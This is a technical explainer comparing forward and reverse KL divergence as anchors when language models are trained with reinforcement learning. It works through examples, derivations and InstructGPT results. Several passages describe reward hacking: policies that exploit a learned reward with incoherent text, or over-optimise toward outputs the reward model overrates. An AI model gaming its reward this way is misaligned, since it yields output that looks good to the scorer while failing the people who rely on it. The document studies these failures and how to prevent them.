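# Forward and reverse KL divergence as anchors for language models trained with reinforcement learning

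## The two directions of KL divergence and the two anchors

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some input, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the input and the tokens before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of human writing, adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to what people wrote. The pretrained model imitates writing in general. To train it for a particular task, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, some procedure gives each output a score called the reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs that scored well. During this training, the model is usually called the policy.

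The reward can come from people or from a program. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a second model to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward. In mathematics and coding, a checker often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In either case, a policy can get a high average reward even if it has lost much of human language.

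A language model trained with reinforcement learning can lose variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. A policy that spreads its outputs over the three correct answers earns an average reward of 1, but so does a policy that always returns the same correct answer, so the reward doesn't favour the varied policy. Researchers call the shift towards repeating one answer "diversity collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward itself.

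A policy can also keep human words but change their meanings. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which "an old teaching" came to mean "an old man". When two models train together on a shared task, such a shift does not reduce their reward, because the receiving model learns the new usage along with the sending one, but a person who reads the messages has not learned it. The same paper gives an example of drift in form, where "is it a cat?" shrinks to "is cat?". Language drift is the general term for both kinds of departure from human language during training for reward, and meaning shift refers only to changes in what the words stand for.

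An anchor is a term in the training objective that keeps the policy close to human language or to the model it started from. Two anchors are common. The supervised anchor adds a likelihood loss on human-written text to the reward objective. The other subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the pretrained or fine-tuned model. Both amount to penalties on KL divergence, but in opposite directions.

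### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs y, the definition is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

To compute KL(P‖Q), one divides each output's probability under P by its probability under Q, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by the output's probability under P, and adds up the results for all outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The sum is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The sum is weighted by P, so an output that P never produces adds nothing to it, whatever that output's probability under Q.

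Forward KL is KL(reference || policy), an average over the reference's outputs. Reverse KL is KL(policy || reference), an average over the policy's outputs. In both definitions, the reference may be the distribution of human text or a frozen model.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose someone asks how the film was, and only three replies are possible. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the third is a garbled sentence. One policy has collapsed onto the most likely reply. Another gives the garbled reply more probability than the reference does.

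| | Reference | Collapsed policy | Policy favouring the odd sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was good" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| "I enjoyed it" | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| "Good it film" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL, in nats | 0 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL, in nats | 0 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The collapsed policy scores much worse than the other policy under forward KL but better under reverse KL. In its forward sum, the neglected reply "I enjoyed it" contributes 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01), or 1.43 nats, and the overused reply "It was good" subtracts 0.29. In its reverse sum, the neglected reply has a weight of only 0.01 and contributes slightly less than zero. The surplus on "It was good" adds 0.48 nats, so the omission affects reverse KL only indirectly, through where the missing probability went.

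For the policy that favours the garbled sentence, the reverse divergence is now the larger of the two. The garbled sentence contributes 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01), or 1.02 nats, and the two ordinary replies subtract 0.24, leaving 0.78. The forward sum gives the garbled sentence a weight of only 0.01, so the forward total of 0.31 nats comes almost entirely from the probability that the ordinary replies have lost.

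Forward KL penalizes a policy more for leaving out answers the reference gives, while reverse KL penalizes it more for adding answers the reference doesn't give. Extreme cases make the contrast sharper. A policy that always answers "It was good" has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only log(1/0.60), or 0.51 nats. If the reference gives gibberish no probability, a policy that produces gibberish 30% of the time and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions has an infinite reverse KL but a forward KL of only −log 0.70, or 0.36 nats.

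A collapsed policy has a small reverse KL only if the reference already gives its chosen output a high probability. In the example above, the reverse KL is just 0.51 nats because the reference gave that one reply a probability of 0.60. If the most likely output under the reference had a probability of one in a million, as can easily happen with a long answer, a policy that always produced it would have a reverse KL of 13.8 nats. Whether that is enough to prevent the collapse depends on the reward at stake and the strength of the penalty.

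### Why likelihood on human data approximates forward KL

The supervised anchor does not mention KL divergence. It uses cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y) over human-written texts y, where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to the text. The connection takes one line of algebra. Write h for the distribution of human text and split the logarithm of the ratio:

KL(h || π) = Σ h(y) · log h(y) − Σ h(y) · log π(y)

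The last sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy. The sum before it is the negative of the entropy of human text, which does not depend on the policy. Rearranged:

cross-entropy = KL(h || π) + entropy of h

Training cannot change the entropy of human text, so cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient and the same policy minimizes both. In the film example, the reference stands in for human speakers and has an entropy of 0.72 nats. The cross-entropy is 1.85 nats for the collapsed policy and 1.03 for the other, and subtracting 0.72 from each gives the forward KL values in the table.

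In practice, nobody has access to h. Aboulalaâ (2026) complains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that many accounts of language modelling use the same letter for three things: the unknown law of the language, the distribution of the finite corpus, and the model. The identity holds exactly for the corpus distribution, which gives equal weight to each collected text and zero to all others. A policy that matched this distribution perfectly could only reproduce the collected texts. Real models avoid this because they share parameters across contexts, so raising the probability of one sentence also raises the probability of similar sentences, and because developers stop training early.

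The loss on a dataset only estimates the loss over the true distribution of human language, and the estimate is weakest for rare expressions. If people use a phrase in one reply out of a hundred, a random sample of a hundred replies has a 37% chance of not containing it, in which case a supervised anchor on that sample doesn't directly penalize the model for losing the phrase. Human language contains a great many rare expressions. The samples are also not independent, because, as Aboulalaâ notes, some of the text in a corpus comes in blocks from the same documents. A dataset that a company commissions for fine-tuning also reflects the people who wrote it more than it reflects speakers at large.

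### The two objectives

With x for the input and r for the reward, training with a supervised anchor maximises

average of r(x, y) over the policy's outputs + α · average of log π(y | x) over human data

The coefficient α sets the weight of human text relative to reward. By the identity above, the added term equals −α times the forward KL from the data distribution, plus a constant. Lu and colleagues use the same construction as a baseline. They minimise the task loss plus α times the supervised loss on the pretraining data, with α set to 1 by default.

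Training with a reverse-KL penalty maximises

average of r(x, y) over the policy's outputs − β · KL(π || reference model)

where beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this KL by going through all outputs: with a vocabulary of ordinary size there are, by Aboulalaâ's count, roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens. Ziegler and colleagues get round the sum by changing the reward of each sampled output to

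r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / reference(y | x) ]

Since the policy generates the samples, the average of the logarithm over many of them is the reverse KL. With beta at 0.1, the policy that favours "Good it film" is penalised 0.34 each time it produces that sentence, because it gives the sentence thirty times the reference's probability. When it produces "I enjoyed it", which it uses less often than the reference does, it receives a bonus of 0.026. In the sentiment experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty kept the policy close to a model of ordinary book prose. They write that without the penalty, the policy would have earned its reward with incoherent text.

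The two anchors can be used together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an objective that combines the penalty with a likelihood term on pretraining documents. OpenAI added such a term when it trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned on human preferences, because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's results on public language benchmarks.

### What mass-covering and mode-seeking mean

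Forward KL is described as mass-covering, meaning that the fitted distribution spreads over everything the target contains, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on one of the target's peaks, or modes. Much of the argument about direction relies on these labels, which come from cases where the model is too simple to match its target. The standard illustration, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) reproduces, fits a single bell curve to a target with more than one peak.

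Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −3 and 3. The single bell curve with the lowest forward KL matches the mean and variance of the whole target, so it is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. It peaks midway between the target's two peaks, where its density is about 28 times the target's. Its forward KL is 0.46 nats, compared with 8.3 for a narrow bell curve on just one of the peaks. Under reverse KL, the narrow curve scores better, at 0.69 nats compared with 0.94 for the wide one. Forward KL therefore selects a model that covers both peaks but also produces values between them that the target rarely produces, while reverse KL selects a model that produces only plausible values but leaves out half of them.

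If a model is flexible enough to match the target exactly, both divergences are zero at the same point, so the choice of direction makes no difference to the ideal result. How closely large language models resemble the single bell curve is disputed. Aboulalaâ points out that the true distribution of a language lies, in general, outside the family of distributions that a model can represent. Lambert, however, objects that the usual intuition assumes a policy with one peak, whereas a pretrained language model has many, and *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) allows that highly expressive models may weaken both tendencies. There is some misfit, but far less than when a single bell curve is fitted to a two-peaked target, so the label "mode-seeking" alone does not establish that a large model under reverse KL will collapse.

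*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a way to strengthen mode-seeking rather than treating it as a defect, arguing that mode-seeking objectives often produce better policies.

Direction can still matter on the way to a shared optimum, and training usually stops before it gets there. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) derives one step of gradient descent for a policy that can represent the target exactly, with a free parameter for each output. Apart from the learning rate and a normalising constant, the log-probability of an output changes by

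- forward KL: target(y) − π(y)
- reverse KL: π(y) · ( log [ target(y) / π(y) ] + KL(π || target) )

The reverse step is multiplied by π(y), so it barely changes an output that the policy has almost stopped producing, however much the target favours it. With the film reference as the target and the collapsed policy as the starting point, the forward step for "I enjoyed it" is 0.38 and the reverse step is 0.04, so the forward direction restores the lost reply about nine times as fast. For the policy that overuses "Good it film", the reverse direction corrects faster, with a step of −0.79 against −0.29 for the forward direction. The two directions therefore differ in how fast they correct omission and invention as well as in how heavily they penalise them, and here the difference in speed does not depend on the policy being too simple.

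Papers on reinforcement learning often use these labels for the divergence between the policy and a target distribution that already takes the reward into account. The objective of reward minus a reverse-KL penalty has such a target, which is the reference model reweighted by the reward. When *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames reverse KL for collapse, it means reverse KL from this kind of target, not the penalty's reverse KL from the reference model.

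### Direction, reference and source of samples

The supervised anchor uses forward KL with human data as its reference, and its loss is computed on a fixed set of texts. The reverse-KL penalty uses a frozen model as its reference and is computed on-policy, meaning on samples from the current policy. A developer who replaces one anchor with the other changes the KL direction, the reference, and the source of the texts all at once. If the new policy is more varied or more faithful to English, the developer can't tell which change was responsible.

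The choice of direction and the choice of anchor go together for practical reasons. Forward KL requires samples from the reference and the policy's probabilities for them. A corpus provides the samples. It doesn't provide the human probability of each text, but that appears only in an entropy term that doesn't depend on the policy, so training can ignore it. Reverse KL requires the reference's probability for each text the policy generates. A corpus gives any new sentence a probability of zero, which would make the divergence infinite. A frozen model gives every sentence some probability, so reverse KL normally uses a model as its reference.

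Other combinations are possible. Sampling from the frozen model and raising the policy's likelihood of those samples gives forward KL without human data. Lambert places this direction close to distillation, the training of one model to imitate another. Lu and colleagues propose applying a likelihood loss to text generated by a copy of the model that has just been trained on the task reward, so their imitation step uses neither human text nor a frozen reference. Forward KL from a target that includes the reward is harder to arrange because nobody can sample from that target directly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* identifies this as the obstacle that keeps methods using reverse KL.

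One can also estimate forward KL from the policy's own samples by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the reference to its probability under the policy. The estimate is correct on average but can be badly wrong in any one batch. In the film example, the collapsed policy produces "I enjoyed it" once in a hundred replies, so about six in ten batches of fifty replies will not contain it. Those batches are missing the reply that forward KL is meant to penalize the policy for neglecting. The estimate from such a batch is about −0.3 nats, although the true value is 1.13 and a KL divergence cannot be negative.

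The source of the samples sometimes determines the direction of the KL. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* analyses training that raises the likelihood of sampled outputs in proportion to a weight based on their reward. The paper proves that this procedure minimises a forward KL against the optimal policy when it uses a fixed set of samples from the reference model. On fresh samples from the current policy, it minimises a regularised reverse KL.

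## The case for supervised likelihood on human data

The main reason to use a supervised anchor is that its examples come from people, so a phrase stays in the training data even after the policy stops producing it. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every thousand human texts but only one of every million policy outputs. A sample of 256,000 policy outputs has only a 23% chance of containing the phrase, so a penalty computed on that sample usually has no example of it. Two million human texts would contain the phrase about 2,000 times, and each occurrence adds to the loss and pushes the phrase's probability back up.

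The supervised anchor also works without a frozen model. With a reverse-KL penalty, developers keep this second network in memory and run it on every sample. If it has 175 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, it takes up 350 gigabytes. Developers save this memory and computation only if they drop the penalty altogether, and the supervised loss takes computing time of its own.

Human data can also come in pairs, each with an input and what a person said about it. Suppose a model that describes coloured squares has swapped "red" and "blue" during training. If the two colours are equally common, half of its descriptions still mention red and half mention blue, as human descriptions do, so the swap would not change a likelihood loss on the descriptions alone. With pairs, the loss is the average of −log π(description | square), and a model that gives the human word a probability of 0.01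 has a loss of 4.6 nats on every square. Paired data therefore links words to what they describe, which unpaired text does only through the surrounding words.

### How training combines the two losses

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, introduced the term "supervised self-play" for methods that combine imitation of human data with reward from a game between models. In one of their games, a speaker model sees a picture and writes a description, and a listener model tries to pick out that picture from a set of ten. A supervised update raises the speaker's probability of a human caption and trains the listener to find the picture from that caption. A self-play update replaces the caption with the speaker's own message and trains both models on whether the listener finds the picture. (The gradient passes from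 the listener back to the speaker, which takes the place of reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.)

They argue for using both reward and human examples because the target language is known to agree with the examples and to let speakers do well at the task. With reward alone, the two models could agree on any private code. Human examples alone don't determine what to say about inputs missing from the dataset. A language that meets both constraints is more likely to be the right one.

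There are several ways to schedule the supervised and self-play updates. The simplest is to finish all the supervised updates before self-play begins, which worked better than the reverse order. A random schedule makes a supervised update with probability q at each step and a self-play update otherwise. A fixed schedule first trains on human data until the model stops improving, then repeats a cycle of l self-play updates and m supervised ones. Some versions freeze the speaker during self-play so that the reward can't change its language.

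When the steps are small, alternating has about the same effect as minimising a weighted sum of the two losses. Under the random schedule, the effective weight on human data is α = q/(1 − q), so q = 0.2 gives the human data a quarter of the weight of the reward. Under the fixed schedule, α = m/l. Long cycles behave differently because the policy can move far before the next correction. Lowe and colleagues observed that performance on the human language usually fell after a run of self-play updates and recovered after the supervised updates that followed.

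Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, added the two gradients together at every step when they trained InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of outputs, and then applied PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. During this last stage, they maximised

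average of [ r(x, y) − β · log ( π(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) ] over the policy's outputs + γ · average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z

The coefficient γ (gamma) does the job of α in the previous section. One round of training went as follows:

1. The policy answered 512 customer prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the KL penalty, with β at 0.02, reduced or raised the score.
2. The program divided the answers into minibatches of 64 and computed the PPO gradient for each.
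3. It drew random text from GPT-3's training data, eight examples for every answer, and computed the gradient of their likelihood.
4. It multiplied the second gradient by γ, set to 27.8, added it to the first, and updated the policy.

The full run used 256,000 answers and so about two million pretraining examples. This ratio of eight examples per answer was a compromise, and it doubled the training time. With four examples per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training, which means that the anchor was not keeping the model close to that text. With 32, preliminary results showed better human ratings, but training took a few times as long.

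### The pretraining mix against a larger KL penalty

Reinforcement learning worsened some benchmark results even with the KL penalty in place. Ouyang and colleagues used pretraining text to try to repair them. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a human answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty | The same with pretraining text |
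|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

Recovery was sometimes much weaker without worked examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 13.08 without pretraining text and 15.23 with it. A model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.79, so most of the drop probably came before reinforcement learning.

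Raising beta did not produce the same recovery when Ouyang and colleagues tested it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using SQuAD v2 and DROP. With γ at 20 or more, the losses on these tests disappeared and the reward fell only slightly. When they set γ to zero and raised beta as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, the scores never fully recovered and the reward fell significantly. The choice of reference model doesn't explain the failure, since the results were similar whether the penalty used the original GPT-3 or the model from which reinforcement learning started.

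This is the most direct early comparison of the two anchors, and the supervised one did better, but the result does not show that the direction of the KL was responsible. The penalty applied only to answers to customer prompts, while the supervised term applied to the whole range of GPT-3's training text. A penalty in either direction would have done little to constrain the model on other kinds of text if training never computed it there. Isolating the effect of direction would also require computing reverse KL on the model's continuations of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to the pretraining data distribution.

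Most of these tests measure retained skill, but two others in the same paper come closer to measuring variety. In Winogender, the model chooses between two sentences that differ in the gender of a pronoun, and the score is the entropy of that choice, with a maximum of 1 bit. The largest GPT-3 scored 0.735. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 0.618, and adding the pretraining text brought it back to 0.737. When the prompt began with an instruction to be respectful, the three scores were 0.796, 0.527 and 0.696, so the recovery was partial. On CrowS-Pairs, a similar test of stereotypes, the scores with that instruction were 0.362, 0.270 and 0.243, so there was no recovery. The anchor may restore the old distribution on text that resembles the pretraining data and do less elsewhere.

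### The supervised loss as an adversarial regulariser

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason for using a supervised term to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. A reward model learns from a finite set of human comparisons, which many different reward functions fit about equally well. These functions give similar scores to responses like those in the data but can give very different scores to others.

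The proposal is to choose the policy that does best against an adversary who picks the reward function. For any given policy, the adversary minimises

η · average of [ r(policy's response) − r(baseline response) − β · KL(π || reference model) ] + loss of r on the human comparisons

The first term lowers the reward of the policy's responses relative to a baseline, such as the responses that people preferred. The formula needs a baseline because comparisons only reveal differences in reward. The last term keeps the adversary's choice of reward consistent with the comparisons. If the policy relies on a kind of response that nobody has compared with anything, the adversary can lower the reward for those responses without fitting the data any worse, so the policy gains nothing from using them.

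Nobody could easily train a language model on that objective as it stands. Under certain conditions on the set of reward functions, however, the order of the two choices doesn't matter, so the adversary can choose first. The best policy for a fixed reward then has an exact formula:

π(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β · log(π/reference) + β · log Z. After substitution into the adversary's objective, Z cancels, and what remains to minimise, apart from a constant, is

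ηβ · average of −log π(baseline response) + preference loss

The first part is an ordinary supervised loss. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

A small example shows what the supervised term adds. There are three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so a policy that gives half its probability to c, the worst response, can still minimize the loss. With −log π(a) added, the loss is lowest only when a has all the probability.

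Liu and colleagues also argue that a larger beta would not be enough, because in DPO beta only changes how strongly each comparison counts in the gradient, whereas the supervised loss changes the gradient's direction. They prove a bound on the trained policy's shortfall in true reward relative to any policy that the comparisons cover well. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so four times as much data halves it.

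The proof supports adding a supervised term to a reverse-KL penalty but not removing the penalty, because the exact formula for the best policy depends on it. The supervised text need not be written by humans, since the baseline can be the initial model's own responses. Protecting against a misleading reward also doesn't guarantee varied responses. In the three-response example, the supervised loss produces a policy that gives a single answer.

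The experimental gains over DPO were small. With GPT-4 as the judge, the version with the supervised loss won 56% of comparisons for one 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for another, on 150 prompts each. The sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so both results are consistent with a tie. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions scored out of ten, scores rose from 7.28 to 7.38 and from 7.69 to 7.92.

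### Recent recipes and conflicting gradients

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually apply the two methods in sequence, and *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) describes this as the prevailing practice for reasoning models. The supervised loss then shapes the starting point for reinforcement learning but no longer acts on the policy during it. A supervised term during reinforcement learning is still common in research on single-stage training, where, according to *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, methods often maximise the reward objective plus μ times a supervised one. This has the same form as InstructGPT's objective, but the supervised examples are expert solutions with their reasoning, and the term is meant to teach the model to solve problems rather than to preserve ordinary language.

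The two losses may work against each other when combined. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) derives both gradients from one objective, which rewards success and closeness to a set of demonstrations, and concludes that training can optimise them together "without intrinsic conflict". The derivation shows that the combination is coherent, but any two losses can be added to form one objective, so it doesn't show whether progress on one term hinders progress on the other.

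Measurements suggest that the supervised gradient sometimes opposes the reinforcement gradient. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that the conflict ratio between the two stayed close to 0.5 throughout joint training. If this ratio is the fraction of parameters that the two gradients push in opposite directions, two unrelated gradients would also give 0.5, so the result is weak evidence that they oppose each other.

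*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a clearer case in a translation game, where one model translates French into English and a second translates the English into German. The two gradients on the first model were roughly perpendicular at first, but began to point in opposite directions late in training, when the model's English collapsed. A larger α only delayed the collapse, and it lowered the task score. The suspected cause was a mismatch between the general text used for supervision and the image captions used in the game.

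The timing alone doesn't prove that the conflict caused the collapse. When training on a weighted sum of losses settles, the two gradients must cancel, so they are also opposed at a stable compromise. Lu and colleagues likewise call the exact mechanism unclear. Their remedy applies the losses at different times. In their earlier method, the model imitates a copy of itself that was trained on the reward. The remedy adds human data to the copy's training, and the original never receives both gradients at once. This avoided the collapse in their game. Choosing human data that resembles the task also addresses the mismatch directly.

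### The limits of the human data

Even a large dataset contains only a tiny share of what people could say. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 models from different random starting points with 10,000 examples and self-play, and the models often made different predictions about the same image, so human examples and reward together did not determine a single language. Supporters of supervised likelihood usually reply that a model generalises from examples, and that reward can help with what the examples don't cover. In a very small version of Lowe and colleagues' games, models that had learned some words from supervised data then assigned the remaining words sensibly during self-play. A developer who needs more text can also rehearse on samples from the initial model, although the anchor then no longer draws directly on human data.

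A harder problem arises when the policy can do better than the people who wrote the data. Suppose people answer a type of question correctly 60% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the policy could learn to be right every time. With a supervised anchor on those human answers, the policy's best share of correct answers, p, satisfies

p(1 − p) + α(0.6 − p) = 0

When α rises from 0.1 to 1, p falls from 96% to 77%. The anchor preserves human mistakes as well as human variety because both are in the data.

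InstructGPT shows something similar on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning raised the share of true and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but only to 29% with the pretraining text added. The difference was much smaller in the largest model, where the share rose from 25% to 75% without the added text and to 69% with it.

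One reply is to apply the anchor and the reward to different inputs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. They found that the pretraining text made little difference to which answers their contractors preferred. The TruthfulQA results show that the separation is incomplete, since both losses change the same parameters. Another reply is to keep only the best human data, as Liu and colleagues do by imitating preferred responses, but this gives up some of the breadth that made human data attractive as an anchor. Critics may also cite *RL's Razor* (2025), which finds that supervised fine-tuning on a new task causes substantial forgetting of old skills, a problem that *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also studies. Those experiments use the supervised loss to teach something new, so they don't directly test using it to rehearse old text.

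The supervised anchor is weakest at preventing outputs that are absent from the human data. Suppose a policy starts with ordinary replies that receive no reward, then finds a new string, absent from the human data, that receives a reward of Δ. If the policy moves a share ε of its outputs to the new string and keeps the proportions among the others, the anchor's penalty is −α · log(1 − ε), whether the string is a slightly unusual sentence or gibberish. The optimal share is 1 − α/Δ, so with α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the policy would produce the new string 90% of the time.

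Raising α above Δ would stop this, but it would also strengthen the pull towards human mistakes. Combining the supervised anchor with a reverse-KL penalty is more practical. When Ouyang and colleagues kept the pretraining text and varied beta, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

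## The case for a reverse-KL penalty

Unlike a supervised anchor, a reverse-KL penalty is far larger for gibberish than for an odd but readable sentence, because it depends on each output's probability under the reference model. This is the main reason to prefer it when the danger is invented text.

### From melodies to language models

Control theorists had already studied agents that pay for departing from a prior policy when Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to music. They trained a small network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. They then froze one copy and trained another with rewards for following rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. Their objective was

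average reward / c − KL(policy || frozen copy)

Multiplying by c gives the objective that developers now use for language models, with c in place of beta. The rules only partly described what makes a melody pleasant, so the policy had to keep what the network had learned from real songs.

A network trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the frozen copy. That is a probability of about one in 38, and the network had 38 possible actions at each step, so the frozen copy predicted its notes about as well as a uniform guess would. The penalised versions all stayed closer to the frozen copy. They also cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred their melodies to those of the original network. The listening test left out the rules-only network, so it doesn't show how much the penalty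 itself improved the music.

The penalty combines two incentives, which become visible when one splits the logarithm:

−KL(π || reference) = average of log reference(y) over the policy's outputs + entropy of π

The first term favours outputs that are likely under the reference, and the entropy favours spreading probability over many outputs. The simplest variant that Jaques and colleagues tried had only the first term, and its best policy always makes the same choice. In the film example with no task reward, that policy would answer "It was good" every time.

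Ziegler and colleagues tried removing the reference and keeping an entropy bonus when they trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone. The model wrote text such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this text 99.97% positive.

In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used the full penalty both to preserve variety and to keep the policy in the region where the learned reward was still accurate. They also asked people to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy near the reference model. Runs with the same beta sometimes ended with quite different KL from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted beta during training to hold the KL at a chosen value, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment.

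### The policy that maximises the objective

The exact formula for the best policy, which Liu and colleagues used in their argument for a supervised term, takes a few lines to derive. For a single input, write the penalised objective as

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / reference(y) ]

The reward r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

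The product in the denominator does not add up to one over all outputs. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

target(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π || target)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the target itself.

For any two outputs a and b, the target satisfies

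target(a) / target(b) = [ reference(a) / reference(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

If replies a and b earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. The two ordinary film replies, for example, stay at 60 to 39 however large their shared reward is.

Maximizing reward alone gives a very different optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or outputs, if several tie. This would still happen with better exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best output lowers the average reward. Suppose "It was good" has a reward of 1, "I enjoyed it" has 0.9 and the garbled reply has 0. The best policy never produces "I enjoyed it" without a penalty, but produces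 it 19% of the time when β is 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence for each possibility and then normalises. Here the reference is the prior and exp(r/β) serves as the evidence. Training minimises the policy's reverse KL from the posterior, a procedure statisticians call variational inference.

This reading separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Suppose a dialogue model must never curse. Its designers can define a target that assigns zero probability to every text with a curse word and rescales the rest, so all other texts keep their relative probabilities. They can then train a policy towards this target, or sample from the unchanged reference and discard any text that contains a curse.

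The Bayesian reading only partly justifies the penalty. Treating exp(r/β) as evidence is a choice, and Bayes' rule does not determine β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The account also does not explain the observation that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL during training.

The reading is also better support for the target than for reverse KL as the way to approach it. The same paper cites methods that minimise forward KL from a target of this kind and get comparable results. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, accordingly treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, the broader practice of training a model towards a chosen distribution. (Replacing the penalty itself with forward KL from the reference would change the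 target.)

A training run may also fall short of the target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward at each distance from the reference, and their policies were still well below it after two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap.

### The cost of invented text

Suppose a policy moves 30% of its probability to strings that together have a probability of e^−100 under the reference, and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Its reverse KL is

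0.30 · log( 0.30 / e^−100 ) + 0.70 · log 0.70 = 29.4 nats

Its forward KL is only 0.36 nats, as in the earlier example of a policy that produces gibberish 30% of the time. If the strings had a probability of e^−200 instead, the reverse KL would roughly double to 59.4 nats and the forward KL would stay the same.

A string of only twenty tokens has a probability of about e^−100 under the reference if the reference gives each token about 0.7%. A long, ordinary sentence can be just as improbable, but a policy close to the reference also produces that sentence very rarely, so the ratio of the two probabilities stays near one and the penalty stays near zero.

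The difference carries over to the policy that training aims for. In the earlier case where one new string earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns nothing, the supervised anchor allowed the string 90% of the outputs, whatever it was. Under a reverse-KL penalty with β at 0.1, its share depends on its probability p under the reference:

share = p · e^10 / ( 1 − p + p · e^10 )

For a slightly unusual sentence with p at one in a thousand, the policy produces the sentence 96% of the time, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy. For a string with p at e^−100, the policy produces the string less than once in 10^39 samples. The reward for that string would have to reach 10 before the policy produced it half the time.

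The penalty also applies to what the policy actually writes, one token at a time. The logarithm of the ratio splits into a sum over tokens:

log [ π(y) / reference(y) ] = Σ log [ π(token | earlier text) / reference(token | earlier text) ]

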